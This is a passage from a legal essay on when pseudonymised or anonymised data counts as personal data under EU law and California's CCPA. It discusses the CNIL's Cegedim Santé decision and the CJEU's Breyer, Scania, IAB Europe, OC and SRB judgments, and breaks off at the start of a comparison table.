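Stalla-Bourdillon and Knight rejected the idea that anonymised status is permanent. They argued that anonymised data can become personal again, depending on what its recipients do with it and which other data they connect it to, so recipients must keep handling it responsibly. El Emam and Álvarez (2015), in *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014*, credited the Working Party with clarifying some topics but thought it had not advanced understanding of other critical ones.

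One reason for strictness is that nobody can recall a file that strangers have downloaded, so a holder who considers only the attacks that are likely today leaves its data open to those of ten years later. The Working Party contrasted anonymisation, which should have no time limit, with encryption, where a key protects a message for a limited period and most keys then in use would need enlarging around 2020. It also expected attacks to improve. Researchers could already match posts to bloggers by writing style across 100,000 blogs, with a precision close to 80%, and the Working Party thought that accuracy would rise. It noted that there was no mature way to estimate in advance how much time or effort re-identification would take, which makes it hard to say which means are reasonably likely to be used.

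This argument is good for published data but weaker for data that stays under the holder's control. The Working Party advised holders to reassess the risks regularly and adjust their safeguards rather than "release and forget". A hospital that lets researchers work only on its own computers can do that, so a legal test based on the reasonable likelihood of re-identification causes it little difficulty, even if the result changes over time. Since the Working Party found that no technique met its three criteria with certainty, an authority applying the opinion still had to decide how much risk was too much.

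### Cegedim Santé

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, faced that decision when it fined the company Cegedim Santé €800,000. *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024* (2024) gives its reasons. The company sells software to about 25,000 medical practices. It gave a discount to doctors who joined an "observatory" and let the software extract their patients' records, which the company's customers used for health studies. The records contained no names, but they included each patient's year of birth, sex, occupational category and region, with dates of consultations, diagnoses, prescriptions, sick leave and test results. Each patient had a code that stayed the same in every file a doctor sent, though a patient who saw two doctors had two codes.

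The company considered all this data anonymous, so it had neither asked patients for explicit consent nor sought the CNIL's authorisation. French law required one or the other. The company argued that the law allows an acceptable level of risk, that several patients might share the same traits, and that nobody could know whether a particular person was in the database.

Under the CNIL's approach, data that passes all three of the Working Party's tests can count as anonymous, and the holder of data that fails may still prove that the risk of re-identification is negligible. Cegedim Santé's data failed because the code singled out each patient and linked that patient's visits. The company pointed to a public French file of health reimbursements that counts as anonymous although it is more detailed than the company's data in many respects. The CNIL replied that each row in that file is a reimbursement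 and that nothing links one patient's rows.

The CNIL then looked at the actual risk. Its investigator took a small extract of the data and, using only Excel and the company's list of codes, traced the medical history of a 12-year-old with a long-term illness. The company's expert also found that k was 1, so someone could isolate a single patient. The company's risk analysis combined only birth year, sex and whether the patient had children, although the database held far more, and it covered only data from after 2022. The expert had also assessed how likely the data was to leak to someone able to name the patients, but the CNIL held that security, however good, has no bearing on whether data is personal. That makes it hard to argue that controlled access can take de-identified records outside the law.

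The investigator did not find out the child's name. The CNIL considered this unnecessary because the law requires only that a person be identifiable, and it inferred from how detailed the data were that someone could find the name by reasonable means. Neither side measured how often an attempt to name a patient would succeed, so the company's objection that the investigator's demonstration was theoretical had some force, but the CNIL placed the burden of proof on the data holder.

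On 13 February 2026 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected the company's appeal, along with the cases of two companies in the same group. HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation* puts those two companies' fines at €800,000 and €200,000. According to the court's digest of its decisions (Conseil d'État, 2026), pseudonymised data is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant because identifying someone would be unfeasible in practice, for example if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The test comes from a 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice and does not mention irreversibility.

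By March 2021, one of the group's two databases covered 13.4 million consultations and 4 million patient codes, and the other had about 78 million customer codes from 8,500 pharmacies, according to law.co.il's *France’s High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (2026). The databases included doctors' registration numbers, which anyone could look up online, and the court thought patients with rare treatments were particularly exposed. It did not matter whether the companies had ever tried to identify anyone, as Inside Privacy's *France’s Highest Administrative Court Upholds CNIL’s Standard on Anonymization* reports. The court saw no need to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

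It is still unclear how much Cegedim Santé would have had to remove to make its data anonymous. From 2022 it stopped collecting regions, occupations and family details, and recorded height and weight less precisely. It maintained that the data was now anonymous. The CNIL declined to rule on the new version and invited the company to ask for its advice.

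## The Breyer judgment: when a means is "reasonably likely to be used"

The French court's idea that data is anonymous if identifying people would take a disproportionate effort goes back to a German dispute about IP addresses, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2016. Patrick Breyer, whom Statewatch's *IP addresses as personal data* describes as a politician and privacy activist, had visited public websites of German federal institutions and objected to the records they kept of his visits.

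Most of these websites logged every visit so that their operators could fend off attacks and have the attackers prosecuted. A log entry contained the page or file requested, any search terms, the time, the amount of data sent, whether the request had succeeded, and the visitor's IP address, a number the server uses to send the page to the visitor. Some connections always keep the same address, but Breyer's addresses were dynamic, meaning his internet provider assigned a new one each time he connected.

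Suppose a log shows that someone at the address 203.0.113.7 searched a ministry's website for "debt advice" at 10:14 on 3 March. The ministry cannot tell who it was. A public directory would not help, because another customer may have the address by the evening. Only the internet provider's records show which subscriber had it at 10:14.

The first German court dismissed Breyer's claim. The appeal court held that the address was personal data if the visitor had revealed his identity on the site, for example by entering an email address that contained his name. Otherwise only the internet provider could name him, so the address was not personal data for the government. Both sides appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which described the scholarly dispute between an "objective" and a "relative" criterion (the absolute and relative approaches) and referred the question to the CJEU.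 An EU judgment from 2011 had classed IP addresses as personal data, but it concerned internet providers, which know their subscribers' names.

### From the address to the subscriber

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU began with the 1995 directive's definition of personal data. A dynamic IP address does not identify anyone directly, since it reveals neither who owns the computer nor who was using it. But the definition also covers people who can be identified "indirectly", and the Court inferred that information can be personal data even if it does not identify someone by itself. Since the directive's Recital 26 also counted means reasonably likely to be used by people other than the controller, the Court concluded that one party need not hold all the information needed for identification.

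The addresses could therefore be personal data for the websites even though the provider held the identifying records. This depended on whether combining the addresses with those records was a means "likely reasonably to be used". The Court held that a means does not meet this test if the law prohibits the identification, or if identification is practically impossible because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour, so that the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant".

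German law did not allow the provider to give a subscriber's name directly to a website. However, if someone attacked the site, its operator could apparently contact the competent authority, which could then obtain the name from the provider and start criminal proceedings. The Court left the German judges to verify that this legal route existed. It reasoned that the operator, with the help of the authority and the provider, had a means reasonably likely to be used to identify the subscriber. A dynamic IP address is therefore personal data for a website operator that has such legal means.

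Breyer won on the definition of personal data, but he did not get the ban on storage he wanted. German law, on a strict reading, let operators use visitors' data without consent only to provide the site and charge for it, and required them to delete the rest after the visit. The CJEU held that a state cannot bar the processing of a whole category of data in this way without allowing the operator's interests to be weighed against the visitor's. An operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping its site running, a point the Court made in the headline of its press release, *The operator of a website may have a legitimate interest* (2016). Data protection law applied to the government's logs, but the government could still argue that it was entitled to keep them.

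### What "likely" meant

The chance that anyone would trace a particular visitor was tiny, because the legal channel opened only after an attack and hardly any visitors attack a government website. If "likely" referred to how often identification would happen, Breyer's addresses would probably not have qualified as personal data. The Court was satisfied that a usable legal channel existed, without estimating how often authorities used it, how long a request took or how many succeeded. It applied this reasoning to every address in the logs, including those of harmless visitors.

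When an operator stores an address, it does not know which visitor will turn out to be an attacker, so it stores every address in order to have the attackers traced. The institutions could hardly argue that nobody was likely to identify visitors from logs they kept partly for that purpose. A holder that keeps data for some other reason, such as measuring traffic, has a better argument, though the Court's wording makes no exception for it.

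Under this approach, whether data is personal also depends on national law. The same log might be personal data in a country where the police can get a subscriber's name for a website operator, but not in one where they can't. The operator would have to know the rules on criminal investigations to find out whether the GDPR covers its server logs.

The CJEU did not say whether it was adopting the absolute or the relative approach, but the judgment fits the relative approach better, provided that a holder's means include what it can get from others. If the internet provider's knowledge had been enough to make the addresses personal data for everyone, the Court would not have needed to look for a legal channel between the provider and the websites. It also limited its answer to website operators that have legal means of identifying the visitor. Supporters of the absolute approach could still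 cite the Court's statement that the information needed for identification may be spread over several parties.

### A ban that somebody may break

Under the Court's threshold, a means does not count if identification is "prohibited by law or practically impossible". The Court's sentence ends with the condition that the risk of identification be insignificant in reality, but it is unclear whether this condition applies to both cases or only to practical impossibility.

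If the condition that the risk of identification be insignificant applies only to practical impossibility, a legal ban is enough by itself to rule out a means of identification. A hospital that shared coded records could then disregard thieves, blackmailers and curious employees, because what they would do is illegal. The test would exclude nearly all malicious re-identification, which people have most reason to fear, since a stranger who puts a name to a medical record usually has no legal ground under the GDPR for doing so.

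If the condition applies to both cases, a ban matters only to the extent that it prevents identification. The holder would have to consider how tempting the data is, whether anyone would notice an offence and whether the authorities would prosecute it. This reading fits the words "in reality" better, but it is harder to apply because a company can look up whether something is illegal but can only guess how many people will do it anyway. Some trust in the law is also reasonable, because a holder that had to expect every possible crime could treat hardly any data as anonymous.

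A prohibition can reduce a risk without removing it, as IMDb's limits on automated collection did in the Netflix attack. Those limits were contractual, and the Court did not say whether a contractual ban counts as a prohibition by law.

The Court did not have to decide in Breyer whether illegal means count, because German law closed the direct route to identification but left a lawful one open through the authorities. In 2024 the Court repeated the sentence almost word for word without clarifying it. The European Data Protection Board took up the question of illegal means in its 2026 draft guidelines.

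### Three more routes to a name

In later cases the CJEU again looked for a route from the data to a person. The table compares them with Breyer's.

| Holder | Data without names | Missing information and who has it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| German federal institutions | Website visitors' IP addresses | Subscribers' names, which internet providers have | A request through the authorities after an attack |
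| Scania, a Swedish lorry maker | Vehicle identification numbers | Names of owners or users, printed on registration certificates | A repairer sees the certificate when a customer brings in the vehicle |
| IAB Europe, an association for digital advertising | Codes that record internet users' consent choices | IP addresses and similar identifiers, which its members have | The association can require members to hand over the information |
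| OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office | A press release about an unnamed scientist | Her name, which colleagues know and a funding agency's website lists | Recognising her, or searching online |

The Scania case concerned EU rules that require vehicle makers to give independent repairers, parts dealers and publishers the technical information they need to compete with authorised garages. A German association of parts wholesalers complained that Scania made wholesalers look up vehicles by hand and did not supply a list of vehicle identification numbers (VINs), the unique codes that makers assign to individual vehicles. The regional court in Cologne asked, among other things, whether the EU rules gave makers a legal ground under the GDPR for disclosing the VINs.

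In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023), the CJEU held that a vehicle identification number (VIN) is not personal data in itself, but becomes personal data for "someone who reasonably has means" of connecting it with a specific person. A vehicle's registration certificate shows its VIN and the holder's name and address, and may also name an owner or a person entitled to use the vehicle. Someone with access to the certificate can therefore use the VIN to identify a person. But if a haulage company owns the lorry and the certificate names only the company, the VIN need not identify any individual. The CJEU left the Cologne court to decide whether the independent businesses could reasonably make the connection.

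The Court then added that, if they could, the VINs would be personal data for those businesses and "indirectly, for the vehicle manufacturers making it available", even if the numbers were not personal data for the manufacturers on their own. Whether data is personal for the recipient can therefore affect its status for the party that passes it on. Rossello (2024), in *C-319/22 Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v. Scania*, called this the "indirect personal data" riddle.

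One solution is that the numbers become personal for Scania only when it discloses them. Scania would then need a legal ground to send them out but not to store them in its factory. Another is that the numbers are personal for Scania all along because someone who later receives them can identify the owners, which comes close to the absolute approach. The first reading fits the words "making it available" better. It would also apply if the market researcher, who has the invented shop's coded file but not its list of names, sold the file to a debt collector who has obtained the list. The researcher still could not tell who C-405 is, but the sale would expose Ewa just as much as if he could.

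In Scania's case, the law firm Matheson's *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute "Personal Data"* notes that the Court did not state clearly whether only the holder's perspective matters or also that of third parties. Another firm, Bird & Bird, noted that the Court had again avoided specifying when means are "reasonably" likely to be used. The data in that case went to recipients who might know more than the sender. The Court's 2025 judgment concerned the reverse situation, in which an EU agency sent coded data to a consultant who knew less than the agency.

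The Court found that the EU rules on repair information oblige manufacturers such as Scania to disclose VINs, and that this obligation is a sufficient legal ground for doing so even where the VINs are personal data. Only a search by VIN finds the exact data for a particular vehicle, and the case file contained no evidence of a less intrusive method that would work as well.

### A trade association that had never seen the data

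Websites that show a consent banner need to tell advertising companies what the visitor agreed to. Under IAB Europe's rules for its members, software records the visitor's choices in a string of characters, the TC String. The Belgian data protection authority held the association responsible under the GDPR, and the dispute reached the Brussels court of appeal. The association pointed out that it could not itself combine a TC String with a device's IP address and had no direct access to the data its members processed.

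In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the CJEU considered neither point decisive. A TC String contains one user's preferences, so it relates to a person. Someone who links it to an identifier such as an IP address can build a profile of that user and may be able to identify them. The Court held that IAB Europe had reasonable means of identification because it could require its members to provide the information needed to identify users.

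This route was shorter than the one in Breyer, where the German websites needed an attack, a public authority and a provider legally obliged to answer. IAB Europe needed only the rules of its own framework. The judgment also gives associations an awkward incentive to give up the power to check their members' conduct in order to avoid the GDPR, because being able to demand data for those checks may mean that they hold personal data.

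IAB Europe reads the judgment as setting two conditions. The string must be associated with other data, such as an IP address, and IAB Europe must have reasonable means of getting the information. It infers that a string in isolation is not personal data. IAB Europe has an obvious interest in this reading, but the Court's reasoning supports it, because how IAB Europe could get its members' data would have been irrelevant if the string alone were enough.

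### A press release that journalists could decode

On the same day, another chamber of the Court ruled on a claim by a Greek researcher, OC, in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024* (2024), usually cited as *OC v Commission*. In May 2020 OLAF had announced on its website that it had uncovered a "complex fraud" involving research money. The press release did not name OC, but it mentioned a promising young Greek scientist, her father's job at the Greek university that hosted her project, a grant of about €1.1 million from the European Research Council Executive Agency, and a network of more than 40 researchers. A German journalist worked out who she was and published her name on Twitter. OC sued the European Commission for damages.

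The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed her claim in 2022. It considered only what an average reader could learn from the press release. It disregarded the journalist because he specialised in science and already knew things about her that the press release did not contain.

On appeal, the CJEU held that this was the wrong test. Indirect identification always involves additional information, which can come from somebody other than the publisher. The law does not specify who must be able to identify the person. Authorities also write press releases for journalists, so the General Court was wrong to distinguish them from the average reader.

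The Court then considered two kinds of reader. People in the same field who knew her career could recognise her from her sex and nationality, her father's job, the size of the grant and the location of the university. Strangers could identify her through the funding agency's website, which described about 70 projects hosted in Greece, with details such as the project manager, the host institution or the amount of funding. At a minute per project, reading them all would take a little over an hour, and the grant of €1.1 million would quickly narrow the list. The Court found that this effort, together with some further searching online, was not "in any way disproportionate".

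In *OC v Commission*, the Court also considered motive. News of alleged fraud arouses public interest and leads readers, especially journalists, to investigate the person accused. Someone is therefore more likely to spend an hour identifying a person from a press release about a scandal than from a table of bus journeys, even if the search is equally easy. Data holders often consider how hard identification would be, and *OC v Commission* suggests that they should also ask who would want to try.

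OC did not have to prove that any of her colleagues had identified her, since the law requires only that a person be identifiable. The journalist's success in identifying her did not settle the matter in her favour either, because the Court still had to examine whether the means were reasonably likely to be used. El Emam's review of actual attacks is therefore of limited use in court. A low rate of successful re-identification is evidence about the risk, but a holder cannot win just by showing that nobody has yet identified anyone in its data. The French authority later took the same view in the Cegedim Santé case.

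Breyer concerned logs that stayed with the government, so the Court asked what the government could find out. In OC, OLAF already knew the scientist's name, but the case depended on what OLAF's readers could find out. Anyone who publishes data must therefore consider everyone who might read it, including people with special knowledge. The relative approach offers little relief to those who make data public. A commentary on the European Law Blog (2024) concluded that the judgments in OC and IAB Europe limit the relative approach without ruling it out.

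The CJEU sent OC's claim back to the General Court. It also found that the General Court had distorted OLAF's final report by holding that one paragraph of the press release was accurate (eucrim, *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*). In that paragraph, OLAF stated that none of the researchers it contacted had known of their link to the project, but OC maintained that all ten who replied had confirmed taking part. On 1 October 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000 (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment*, 2025).

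## The SRB judgment: data personal for one holder and not for another

In *EDPS v SRB*, named after the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the firm that received the data knew less than the sender, whereas readers of OLAF's press release knew more than it revealed. On 7 June 2017 the SRB decided to write down or convert the capital instruments of Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank, and transfer its shares to a buyer. The SRB then had to decide whether to compensate the bank's shareholders and creditors, so it asked the auditing firm Deloitte whether they would have fared better in ordinary insolvency proceedings.

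In August 2018 the SRB published Deloitte's valuation with a preliminary decision and invited the people affected to respond. They first registered with proof of their identity and their holdings, which only a few SRB staff could see. In November, those who qualified received a link to a form with seven questions. The system gave every comment a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments could not see the names or the key that linked codes to people.

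According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, most of them identical to others. The SRB dealt with the comments about its own decision. In June 2019 it used a secure server to send Deloitte the 1,104 comments about the valuation. When several people had made the same comment, Deloitte received one copy and could not tell how many had made it. The codes stayed on the comments so that the SRB could prove in court that it had considered each one. Deloitte never received the key.

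The SRB's privacy statement did not mention Deloitte, and the Supervisor received five complaints. In June 2020 it reprimanded the SRB for not naming Deloitte as a recipient of personal data. The SRB asked for a review, arguing that the coded comments were not personal data. In a revised decision that November, the Supervisor still found a violation but dropped the reprimand because of the SRB's safeguards. The SRB still wanted the finding annulled, because it could count against the agency if the Supervisor ever considered a fine.

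### The General Court puts itself in Deloitte's position

The Supervisor accepted that Deloitte could not identify anyone from a code, but considered this irrelevant. In its view, data is anonymous only if no additional information exists that could link it to a person. Because the SRB had such information, the Supervisor considered the comments pseudonymised and therefore personal, whoever held them.

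In *SRB v EDPS* (2023), the General Court annulled the Supervisor's decision for two reasons. The Supervisor had presumed that every opinion is personal data, and admitted at the hearing that it had not examined what the complainants wrote. It had also considered only whether the SRB could identify them. The court compared Deloitte to the German websites in *Breyer* and the SRB to the internet provider that knew the subscribers' names. It held that the Supervisor should have put itself in Deloitte's position and investigated whether Deloitte had legal means of obtaining the key.

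The Supervisor appealed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) supported it, and the European Commission supported the SRB. In January 2025, while the appeal was pending, the EDPB published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. *The advocate general's opinion in EDPS v. SRB*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that these guidelines took the Supervisor's side. Weeks later Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court on the case, agreed with the Supervisor about opinions but not about pseudonymised data. The Court followed him on both points in its judgment of 4 September 2025.

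### Opinions relate to their authors

Information is personal data only if it relates to a person and that person is identifiable. The Court held that a personal opinion, as an expression of someone's thinking, is necessarily closely linked to its author. The Supervisor therefore did not have to examine the content, purpose or effect of each comment to show that it related to a person. The Court drew on *Nowak*, a 2017 judgment about a professional exam, where it found that an examiner's comments on a script relate to the examiner as well as the candidate.

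In *Rethinking Personal Data*, the law firm partner Cédric Burton concludes that companies should treat any opinion as personal data by default, even if they later anonymise it. That is sensible advice for the company that collected the opinion, but the holding covers only whether an opinion relates to a person, and the definition also requires that the person be identifiable. An unsigned note in a suggestion box relates to whoever wrote it, but it isn't personal data if nobody can find out who that was.

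### Coded data may not be personal for the recipient

The Court disagreed that the existence of the key settles the matter. The definition of personal data does not mention pseudonymisation, which is a set of measures for reducing risk. Under the recital, courts must assess which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used, which would be pointless if coded data were always personal for everyone. The Court also recalled that in *OC v Commission* it had asked whether readers could work out the scientist's name, even though OLAF already knew it.

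The Supervisor had relied on the recital's reference to identification by "another person". The Court read this as covering only people who have, or may have, access to means of identification. It added that the law cannot impose duties that depend on knowing who people are, such as informing them, on a holder with no way of finding out. This argument is weaker than the others, because Article 11 of the GDPR already deals with such holders while keeping the data within the GDPR's scope.

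Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, criticises the Court for not explaining how the two tests differ. She suggests that a holder must systematically demonstrate the risk of re-identification if it claims that its data is anonymous, but not if it relies on Article 11.

The Court held that the coded comments remained personal data for the SRB because it had the key. For Deloitte they might not be personal data, provided that two conditions were met. Deloitte had to be unable to lift the protective measures while it handled the comments under its own control. The measures also had to prevent Deloitte in practice from identifying the commenters in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other data.

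The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. The Supervisor argued that nothing had prevented the firm from identifying the authors, but the Court could decide the appeal without examining this. It therefore made no finding on whether, for example, the wording of any comment revealed its author.

### The sender must still name the recipient

When controllers collect personal data from people, they must tell them who will receive it. The SRB argued from the wording of this duty that if the comments were not personal data for Deloitte, then Deloitte was not a recipient of personal data and the SRB did not have to name it.

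The Court held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data is part of the relationship between the person and the controller, and arises before any transfer. One of its purposes is to let people decide whether to hand over their data, which they cannot do if they learn about the recipient afterwards. Identifiability must therefore be judged from the controller's point of view at the time of collection. The SRB could identify every author, so it should have named Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

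Burton thinks it mattered that the SRB relied on people's consent, which is valid only if they know what they are agreeing to. Stalla-Bourdillon argues that the duty to tell people about recipients should not depend on consent. The Court's wording favours her view, since the Court stated the rule for the duty in general and also mentioned that people need to know the recipients to defend their rights against them.

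### Who won

| Question | Supervisor (2020) | General Court (2023) | Court of Justice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the comments relate to their authors? | Yes, because they are opinions | The Supervisor had to examine their content, purpose or effect | Yes, because they are opinions |
| Are coded comments personal data for a recipient without the key? | Always | Only if the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the authors | Only if the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the authors |
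| Whose position decides whether the SRB had to name Deloitte? | The SRB's | Deloitte's | The SRB's, at the time of collection |

The SRB lost the case but won on the question that matters most to other organisations. The Court set aside the General Court's 2023 judgment and rejected for good the SRB's argument that the Supervisor had wrongly treated the information as personal data. But in its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that the General Court had been correct on pseudonymised data. Pier Giorgio Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, called the outcome a "Pyrrhic victory" for the Supervisor.

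The Court sent one issue back to the General Court: the SRB's claim that the Supervisor had infringed its right to good administration. The General Court never ruled on it. Alex LaCasse reports in *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court* that it accepted the withdrawal of the case on 19 December 2025, with each side paying its own costs. The remaining claim was procedural and could not have changed the Court's reading of the law, though LaCasse describes the case as ending without a firm definition. The Supervisor's office considers the judgment "fully valid and binding". Because the annulment was set aside and the SRB's action is over, the Supervisor's finding against the SRB stands.

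### The shop, the researcher and the contractor

The invented shop that sends its coded file to a market researcher is in the same position as the SRB. The file is personal data for the shop, so the shop needs a legal ground for sharing it and must tell customers about the researcher when it collects their data. If Ewa asks for her record, the shop can find it under C-405 and must give her a copy.

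The GDPR may not apply to the researcher if he works for his own purposes, cannot get the key and has no other way of identifying a customer. It would apply if the shop left the district and birth year in the file, because he could then use the rowing club's list to work out that C-405 is Ewa. He would hold personal data even though he had never seen the key.

Suppose Ewa learns about the researcher and asks him to delete her record. Burton points out that the researcher couldn't confirm that he has one. Article 11 would let her supply the information needed to identify it, but Burton doubts that the article applies to someone who holds no personal data. Ewa might solve this by asking the shop for her code and sending it to the researcher. He would then know which row was hers, which would arguably make that row personal data for him.

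If the researcher is in the United States, sending him the file may also fall under the GDPR's restrictions on sending personal data abroad. Burton thinks it most likely does, because the file is personal data for the shop. The shop may therefore need the researcher to sign the EU's standard contractual clauses, though he has little reason to accept duties under a law that doesn't apply to him. Stalla-Bourdillon thinks the restrictions don't apply if nobody at the receiving end gets access to personal data. She still expects the shop to need a contract, since limits on who may use the file, and for what, often make it anonymous for the recipient.

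If the shop instead hires an agency to analyse the file on its instructions, the agency is a processor under the GDPR, and Article 28 requires a contract that sets out its duties. The judgment leaves open whether a processor without the key holds personal data. On appeal, the Supervisor argued that Deloitte was not a controller and had a contract with the SRB, so its position should not be considered separately. The Court did not need to examine this argument. Burton infers from the phrase "under its control" that the judges assumed Deloitte had some independence.

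In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the European Data Protection Board took the position that when one entity processes data on behalf of another, the data is personal for both if it is personal for the party giving the instructions. An agency that analyses personal data for an online retailer is therefore bound by the GDPR, while a research institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides for itself what to do with them may not be. The UK's data protection authority makes the same distinction. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* calls the EDPB's position "striking" on the grounds that the SRB case concerned the sharing of data with a processor. But no court ruled that Deloitte was a processor, and the Court of Justice described it as an independent valuer.

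Others would judge the processor by its own ability to identify people. Some participants argued for this at the event covered in the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026). According to Chiara, a processor that cannot identify anyone might then reuse the data for its own purposes, such as training algorithms, without the GDPR applying. The EDPB's rule is easier to defend, because the agency's findings about C-405 go back to a shop that knows C-405 is Ewa, and can affect her just as much as if the agency had known her name.

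### Does the relative approach leave gaps?

At the hearing in November 2024, the EDPS warned that a strict relative approach would make it "too easy" to anonymise data. A company would only have to separate the records from the names and give each set to a different entity. Whether data was personal would depend on the means of countless possible recipients, which nobody could foresee. The burden of proof would also shift to the authorities, which could not know what software each company uses.

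The Supervisor wanted the judges to consider the arrangement as a whole, because the SRB and Deloitte were working on the same consultation and the SRB had the key. It did not defend the absolute approach in its pure form, which it thought would make almost every dataset personal data and the law unenforceable.

The Court relied on its Scania judgment to answer the argument about gaps. If the researcher sold the file to the debt collector who has the list, the customers would count as identifiable for both the sale and anything the debt collector then did with the file. Data can therefore fall outside the law and later come back under it. Chiara draws the odd consequence that a recipient of data that isn't personal may need to take precautions to show that it tried to prevent others from identifying people.

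The Court did not directly decide who bears the burden of proof. The Supervisor had raised the question in a separate ground of appeal, which the Court did not examine because the appeal had already succeeded. Stalla-Bourdillon infers that whoever claims that data is anonymous must prove it, since the Court treated people as identifiable where it "cannot be ruled out" that later recipients have reasonable means of identifying them.

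That phrase is the main support for a narrow reading of the judgment. Almost any file could one day reach someone who can decode it, so if a mere possibility were enough, a recipient could hardly ever treat coded data as anonymous. The EDPB's report records that some of the 115 participants at its event expected such cases to be "extremely rare", while many others thought that only actual or foreseeable transfers should count. The judgment's wording supports the second group, because the Court tied identifiability to "that transfer" and the later recipients' processing. The Court did not say that the file is personal data while it stays with the researcher. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR takes the same narrow view.

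Most lawyers commenting on the judgment see it as a victory for the relative approach. Bird & Bird's *The SRB decision* calls it the first in which the Court explicitly confirmed that data can be personal for the original controller but not for the recipient. In IAPP's *Personal data defined*, the German lawyer Ulrich Baumgartner sees the judgment as continuing the Court's earlier approach and correcting the authorities' "absolutist" one.

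*When data relate to us* (2025), by the European digital rights network EDRi, comes to the opposite conclusion. It holds that the ruling reaffirms the Court's earlier case law without narrowing it, and that pseudonymised data remains personal because re-identification is possible. But the Court refused to infer this from the existence of a key. EDRi is more convincing when it calls the dataset unusual. The SRB had removed duplicates and grouped the comments by theme before it sent them, so the conditions for treating the data as non-personal in Deloitte's hands were easier to meet than they would be for a file with a row of personal details for each customer.

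Stalla-Bourdillon takes a position between these readings. She welcomes the judgment for requiring a case-by-case assessment of the risk, but finds that the Court considered only the recipients a sender expects. A thief who steals the researcher's file may know far more about the town than the researcher does. She would therefore count the researcher's security when deciding whether the data is anonymous for him, while the French authority held in the Cegedim Santé case that security is irrelevant to that question.

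Another gap concerns people whom a holder can single out without naming them. Some of the comments sent to Deloitte were unique, but the Court attached no importance to this. Stalla-Bourdillon thinks the Court was right, because a unique row does not always lead to a person. But she would treat the ability to distinguish people as enough to identify them when a company uses it to profile them, and she cites the IAB Europe judgment in support. Participants at the EDPB's event could not agree on whether singling someone out amounts to identifying them.

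They also disagreed about whether a contractual promise not to re-identify anyone could rule out a means of identification. Some thought it might be enough, while others objected that the parties can renegotiate a contract and that a law can override it. In another article that Chiara quotes, Stalla-Bourdillon proposes that the law should forbid recipients to try to re-identify anyone and require them to protect the data. Under the judgment, a recipient who holds no personal data has no such duties under the GDPR, and only a contract with the sender can impose them.

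## California's definition of deidentified information

California exempts deidentified data only if the business binds every recipient by such a contract, protects the data and publicly promises not to re-identify anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had recommended these three steps in 2012. California wrote them into law only in 2020, after the legislature had passed a different definition and a committee had blocked one similar to the FTC's.

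### From the FTC's recommendation to the voters' text

The FTC's 2012 report, *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change*, set out best practices for companies with data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer, computer or other device. Commenters objected that better technology was making more data linkable. The FTC replied that data is not reasonably linkable if a company takes reasonable measures to de-identify it, commits not to re-identify it and prohibits recipients from doing so.

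The lawyer Peter Swire, a fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, welcomed this as a "Goldilocks solution". He explained in *FTC Deserves Praise for Its De-Identification "Safe Harbor"* that consumer groups worried about how much data new technology could link to individuals, while industry worried that privacy rules would cover almost all data. The FTC asked companies for more than promises. According to *At A Glance*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the first step required "a reasonable level of justified confidence" that nobody could reasonably use the data to infer something about a consumer or link it to one.

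The first version of the CCPA, which California's legislature passed in 2018, defined deidentified information as information that could not reasonably identify, describe, relate to, or be associated or linked with a particular consumer. A business that used such information also had to have technical safeguards and business processes that prohibited re-identification, as well as processes to prevent accidental release. It could not attempt to re-identify anyone, but it did not have to make any public commitment or bind recipients.

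The law firm DWT warned businesses in 2019 that this definition was extremely stringent. DWT's *"De-Identified" Data under the CCPA* points out that an outsider who knows a few of someone's purchases could still find that person's row in a list of transactions, even if the business has deleted every name, address and phone number and can no longer connect any transaction to a customer. The firm thought the legislature had assumed that re-identification would remain possible, since there would otherwise be no reason to require safeguards against it.

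The ban on attempts to reidentify data also discouraged testing, because a retailer that ran the Netflix attack on its own table to check whether the table was safe would have broken the fourth condition.

In February 2019 Assembly Member Irwin introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 873* (2019), which would have replaced the definition with one much closer to the FTC's. It defined deidentified information as information that does not identify a particular consumer and is not reasonably linkable to one. The bill failed in committee on 9 July 2019.

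In November 2020 voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act, an initiative that rewrote much of the CCPA. According to its preamble, some of the 2019 bills would have significantly weakened the law. Yet the definition in the *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act*, now section 1798.140(m) of the Civil Code and operative since 2023, is closer to the failed bill than to the 2018 law.

| | FTC, 2012 | CCPA, 2018 | AB 873, 2019 (failed) | Voters, 2020 |
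|---|---|---|---|---|
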